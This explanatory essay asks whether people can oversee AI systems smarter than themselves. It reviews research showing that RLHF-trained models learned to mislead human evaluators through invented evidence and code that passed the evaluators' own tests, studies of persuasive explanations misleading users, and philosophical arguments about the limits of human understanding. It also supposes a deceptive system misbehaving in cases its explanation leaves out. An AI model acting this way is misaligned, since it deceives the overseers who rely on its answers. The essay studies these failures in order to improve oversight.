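A human simulator's answers match what people would have believed anyway, but a model might also learn to change what people believe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. If people can't always tell which answers are right, the first model can get higher scores by making its answers sound right.

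Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked correctly.

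Training made people approve the models' work more often but barely made the work more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
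| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model gave readers more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

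These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The model that gave the rewards never saw the text, so it could reward arguments for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether they were true.

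Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full texts, a newer model and some changes to the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model.

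Wen and colleagues said that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Still, the experiment is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does when both the model and the evaluator have the information they need. It is more relevant to an overseer who can't check a superhuman system's work, since her approval would also depend heavily on how plausible the work sounded. But unlike the model in the experiment, that system might well have the right answer.

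### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

Newer studies tested more directly whether explanations help people decide when to believe an AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Those with no experience of AI who were given text explanations switched in 76.7% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanations misled them 73.3% of the time. The explanations persuaded these people but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

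*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found much the same. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones, and people's decisions didn't become more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when it was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they were given persuasive explanations.

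People may not notice that they are being misled. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated having explanations as more helpful than having none. They reported using the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the AI was right and 48.1% where it was wrong, a real but small difference. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a model has taught them anything.

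An adviser's good record can add to the problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared AI advisers with human ones. Earlier helpful advice made the AI advisers more persuasive but not the human ones, while telling the truth helped the human advisers more clearly than it helped the AI. Trusting an adviser who has been right before is usually sensible, but a superhuman system could earn that trust on easy questions and then be wrong about a hard one that the overseer can't check.

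One promising remedy is to show people arguments both for and against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The AI was right half the time, so someone who accepted everything would have a false trust of 50%. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards led people to accept more answers. When people saw arguments for both sides, the share of answers they accepted was closest to the share that was right. The study had only 25 people in each condition, but the result fits the reasoning behind debate.

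Testing on people is slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human students during development. Models are easy to mislead, though. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers less often when each answer came with a plausible explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with ordinary explanations and 12.5 with deliberately persuasive ones, so an explanation can mislead even if it wasn't written to persuade. After seeing a plausible explanation, the judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

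### How to tell whether someone has learned

Most of these experiments measured what people decided with an explanation in front of them. To find out whether a model has taught someone, researchers have to take the model away and test that person on new cases. Kim and colleagues propose such a test. For example, after a conversation about what the model counts as a good response, the person would predict its verdict on responses they had not discussed. If nobody can look up the right verdict, researchers can measure whether the person gets better at the task itself, such as winning chess games.

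The new cases should include enough of the model's mistakes. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 new proposals from a model, without any explanations, and that 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. The figures are invented:

| | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| After lesson A | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |
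| After lesson B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

Both lessons raise her total by a similar amount. But lesson A has mainly taught her to trust the model, and she now misses 18 of the 20 flaws. If she accepted everything, she would get 80 right, the same as after lesson B. Her total is therefore a poor measure of whether she can oversee the model, so researchers have to report the two kinds of case separately.

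A comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked, would help too. Its members could study the same number of solved examples without the conversation, which would show whether the teaching added anything. A second test months later would show how much people retained.

The answers used to mark the test also have to come from somewhere other than the teacher. If a human simulator taught someone about the vault and then marked her test, she could get full marks by learning to say that the stolen diamond was safe. An experiment, a formal proof or a search of the vault would give an independent answer. When nobody can check a claim yet, people can only test the teacher on claims they can check, and a human simulator would pass that test too.

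## Are there discoveries that no human could learn?

Even an honest and patient teacher would fail if no human could learn the lesson. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and somewhere to store what doesn't fit in their heads. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the way human minds are built may prevent us from ever understanding some true theories. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will make decisions that cannot be explained both accurately and in a way people can understand.

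They disagree partly because they have different obstacles in mind. A discovery might need a concept that no person can form, its explanation might take more than a lifetime to follow, or it might be a truth that has no short explanation.

### Deutsch's case for universal explainers

The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from the book, and he gave a fuller version to Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). It goes roughly like this:

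1. Explanations are a form of information, and the only way to process information is to compute.
2. Alan Turing showed that one general-purpose machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has the right program and enough memory and time.
3. Human brains are general-purpose in this sense, so an alien or an AI can be faster or have more memory, but it can't do a different kind of thinking.
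4. People can add speed and memory through writing, computers, cooperation and perhaps one day implants.
5. If something were still out of reach after that, it would have to be inexplicable in itself, and Deutsch regards belief in such things as an appeal to the supernatural.

Most computer scientists would accept the second step, but what Deutsch builds on it is open to question, starting with the words "the right program". He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language and create explanations, but that only some kind of nanosurgery could put it there. So by his own account, a brain can have adequate hardware and still be unteachable. He thinks people are different because they already have the program for creating explanations. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Turing's result, and it is hard to test while nobody knows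 how the program works. Deutsch agreed in an interview with Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files II*, that creativity is still unexplained.

Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. Deutsch makes this point himself with dominoes. Someone could arrange them to test whether a number is prime, with one domino that falls only if the number has a divisor. An observer could follow every collision and work out that this domino will never fall, yet learn nothing about prime numbers. Similarly, a person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out every step of a superhuman system's reasoning. One commenter in the online discussion argues that any understanding would then belong to the person and the paper together, not to the person alone.

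Deutsch treats memory and speed as practical matters. He told Harris that if an alien's knowledge took up a terabyte and a brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could enhance their brains. Without enhancement, they could store the knowledge on paper or hard drives, but someone reading plain text at 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,300 years to get through a terabyte. In his interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed as easily as the argument requires.

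### Concepts that a mind can't form

*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain the everyday events that atoms explain, though it might notice that something needed explaining.

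These examples counter Deutsch's charge about the supernatural. Electrons are natural even though monkeys can't think about them. Similarly, a theory could be true, natural and understandable to some other mind even if no human could understand it.

Deutsch's best answer is that people have crossed a threshold that monkeys haven't. Computers have such a threshold. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of computation, but a general-purpose computer can do every kind that a better machine can. If explanation works the same way, the comparison with monkeys fails. McGinn sees no reason to expect that it does, because minds are biological products with particular strengths and blind spots. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to what people have understood so far, since people can't list the concepts they are unable to think of.

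McGinn thinks the link between the brain and consciousness is closed to human understanding. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains the link, but thinks people can't discover that property by introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain reveals only more physical properties. He also argues that a full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that part, people would apparently have to know what the experience is like, which they can't.

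This is a serious argument about consciousness but weak evidence about discoveries in general. McGinn admits that long failure to solve a problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also mentions that John Locke expected people never to learn the true science of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand", having an accurate theory of something and feeling that one grasps a theory. People can feel they grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's account of the planets circling the Earth. McGinn wants to show that people can't have the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the problem bewilders them. People might find the true theory, write it down and use it, and still be bewildered.

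*Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) argues that the biological limits of the human mind don't imply that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can detect it with instruments and describe it with equations. Tools may extend what people can think about as well as what they can perceive.

This is more reassuring for science than for oversight. A company could get an accurate theory from an AI system, confirm the theory's predictions and build products with it, even if nobody understood the theory intuitively enough to notice when the system was misusing it.

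AI could also make McGinn's idea easier to test. Until recently, people had no theories from nonhuman minds, so nobody could check whether people would fail to grasp one. Now researchers can take a concept that helps a machine and try to teach it to people. If someone learns it, people aren't closed to that concept, but they aren't necessarily closed to it if someone fails, as a grandmaster did with one of AlphaZero's concepts.

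### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about superintelligent systems. For some of their decisions, no explanation will be both completely accurate and comprehensible. And for some decisions, no person will completely understand any completely accurate explanation. His main premises are:

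- A decision by a large neural network depends on billions of numbers.
- A useful explanation has to be simpler than the network but keep everything relevant to the decision, which makes explaining a form of compression without loss.
- Some information can't be compressed without loss.
- People have limited intelligence, memory and attention, so some accurate explanations will be too much for them.

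His example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the network's weights is accurate but useless. One that lists only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

The example also shows how much depends on the word "completely". Suppose a rule using the two main facts agrees with the network on 900,000 of a million applications, and the other 100,000 follow no pattern. For a complete explanation, the bank would have to list the exceptions, which takes at least 469,000 bits, or about 59,000 typed characters, and reading that list would not help anyone understand mortgages better.

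An explanation can be far from complete and still be good enough, depending on who needs it. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again. A regulator wants to know whether nationality affected the result, and can find out by changing only the nationality. If the exceptions did come mostly from one nationality, the regulator could describe that pattern in a sentence.

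Yampolskiy replies that there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it, and that an adversary can exploit that difference. Describing KataGo as a superhuman Go player was accurate for nearly every game, but not for games against the program that researchers had trained to beat it. Likewise, a deceptive system might choose to misbehave in the cases that its explanation left out, so a rule that is right 90% of the time is good enough only if the system can't choose which cases make up the other 10%.

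His other example is a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation can be completely accurate about the board while leaving out the program's weights. The compression argument is about explaining the system, so it doesn't show that people can't understand what the system discovers.

Two of Yampolskiy's supporting arguments are weaker. He suggests that no person could grasp a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score. He also compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and points out that Kurt Gödel proved that some true statements are unprovable. But Gödel's result applies equally to machines and people if they start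 from the same axioms, and Yampolskiy concedes that his comparison may not preserve what the decisions are about.

Yampolskiy disagrees with Deutsch less than it seems. Deutsch says that only limits of memory and speed can stop people from understanding something. Yampolskiy accepts that people might be able to follow a superintelligence in theory, "given infinite time", but says that they will fail in practice.

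### Explanations longer than a lifetime

The queen sacrifice also shows that an explanation can be too long even when it contains no difficult idea. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the forced checkmate is a single line of play. With three replies each time, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines to check. Checking them at a minute each would take almost a year and a half of full-time work. A good player might cut that to a few minutes by noticing, for example, that the king can never leave its corner.

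There isn't always such a shortcut. In any formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, some theorems have only very long proofs. If a formula gave the maximum proof length that theorems of each length could need, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement, so no such formula exists. Some theorems therefore need proofs more than a trillion times their own length, and there must be fairly short theorems that no person could live long enough to prove in that system.

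Deutsch can point out that people aren't limited to one system of axioms. Gödel showed that stronger axioms make some proofs enormously shorter, and new concepts can do something similar in ordinary mathematics. The theorem about proof lengths also doesn't show that any result people care about needs an extremely long proof. For five days the Riemann result seemed to need one, until Sernau cut its proof by more than 99%.

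### Truths with no short explanation

Some truths may have no pattern that an explanation could use. Algorithmic information theory makes this precise by defining the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of π look random, but a short program can produce them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

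A counting argument shows why. Write each piece of data as a string of n zeros and ones, and count the possible descriptions that are more than k digits shorter:

number of strings of length n = 2ⁿ

number of descriptions shorter than n − k = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n − k − 1) = 2^(n − k) − 1

Each description can produce only one string, so among binary strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024, and with k = 20 it is fewer than one in a million. Nearly all long strings therefore can't be shortened much.

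This is the argument behind Yampolskiy's claim about compression. It shows that some data can't be compressed, but not that an AI system's decisions are among them. "Nearly all strings" refers to strings chosen at random, and the world isn't random in that way. For example, a few equations can describe centuries of planetary observations.

If some of a system's discoveries had no pattern, a more intelligent mind could store more of them but wouldn't understand them any better. Suppose an AI tested a million compounds against a disease and the ones that worked had nothing in common. Doctors could use the list, but it wouldn't help them or the AI predict which other compounds would work. Such a list isn't open-ended for any observer by the standard of Hughes and colleagues. Once an observer knew roughly how often a compound works, there would be nothing more to learn from the list, as with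 the static on the television.

A result can also be hard to understand even when its description is short. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The rules of chess and a simple search program can reproduce all these results, so in this theory they contain very little information. But a player who has read the rules and the program still doesn't know why the 200th move of a win is right. Yampolskiy himself quotes earlier work saying that this kind of measure captures the amount of information but not how hard it is to understand.

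Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for strings above a certain length, a given set of axioms can't prove that any particular string has no shorter description, even though nearly all long strings have none. So if people fail to find a short explanation for a discovery, they usually can't prove that there isn't one, and they should be slow to give up looking.

### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

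How often people meet a foreign concept depends on where concepts come from. If the world's structure makes certain concepts useful to any learner, a machine should learn many of the same ones as people. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict nearly everything about how it will affect her. Any mind with limited memory that has to predict how gases behave therefore has a reason to discover temperature.

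*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues something similar about neural networks: as they become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, the researchers compared which pictures a vision model treated as similar with which of those pictures' captions a language model treated as similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, if each model listed an item's ten nearest neighbours, the two lists would share fewer than two on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but it leaves room for many differences, and the researchers say they don't know whether to call it strong or weak.

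Later tests have given mixed results. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one text model's representations into another's without training on matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two models organised their concepts differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity merely because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still overlapped to some extent in which items they placed close together.

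These models may agree because they learned from text that people wrote and pictures that people took. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games, and it still reached human chess concepts, which supports the hypothesis. But chess is a small domain that people invented. A system that learned from protein sequences or particle collisions might form concepts that fit those data very well but match nothing in human experience. People would then have to learn those concepts from scratch, even if other machines shared them.

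### An overseer with a deadline

These obstacles leave an overseer with different options:

| Obstacle | Would more time help her? | Could a better machine avoid it? | What she can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept no person can form | No | Yes | Test its predictions and limit its use |
| An explanation too long for a lifetime | Yes, in principle | Partly, by reading faster | Look for a shorter one, divide it among people or have a computer check it |
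| A truth with no short explanation | No | No, it could only store more | Look the facts up and test a sample |

An overseer who has studied a design for a month and still doesn't understand it usually won't know whether she lacks a concept that she could learn next month or one that she could never learn. Deutsch and McGinn would both expect her to be confused at that point.

If Deutsch is right, people can eventually understand any discovery, so better explanations are always worth the effort. But he doesn't say how long that understanding will take. He told Patel that someone from a prehistoric culture would have to learn much of modern civilisation before learning about quantum computers. He also told Harris that people had the capacity for science for almost the whole of human existence, but didn't use it because their cultures were wrong. Understanding that can take a civilisation thousands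 of years is little help to an overseer who has to approve a design within days.

If McGinn is right, she would at some point have a reason to stop trying, but she couldn't tell when she had reached that point. Some of her teachers' failures would also be permanent, so an organisation that insisted on understanding every result would have to give up some results for good.

Yampolskiy's standard is too strict for her to use, because by that standard she would also fail to understand many ordinary systems that people already oversee, including his mortgage network. But he gives a good reason not to abandon explanation. He warns that people who get used to accepting a system's answers without explanation would be unable to tell if it started giving wrong or manipulative ones.

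She can act sensibly without knowing which of them is right. Before she starts, she can write down what she needs to know for this decision, such as whether the design could fail dangerously and how anyone would notice. She can also limit how long she will spend trying to find out, and decide what happens if she runs out of time. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the case for refusing.
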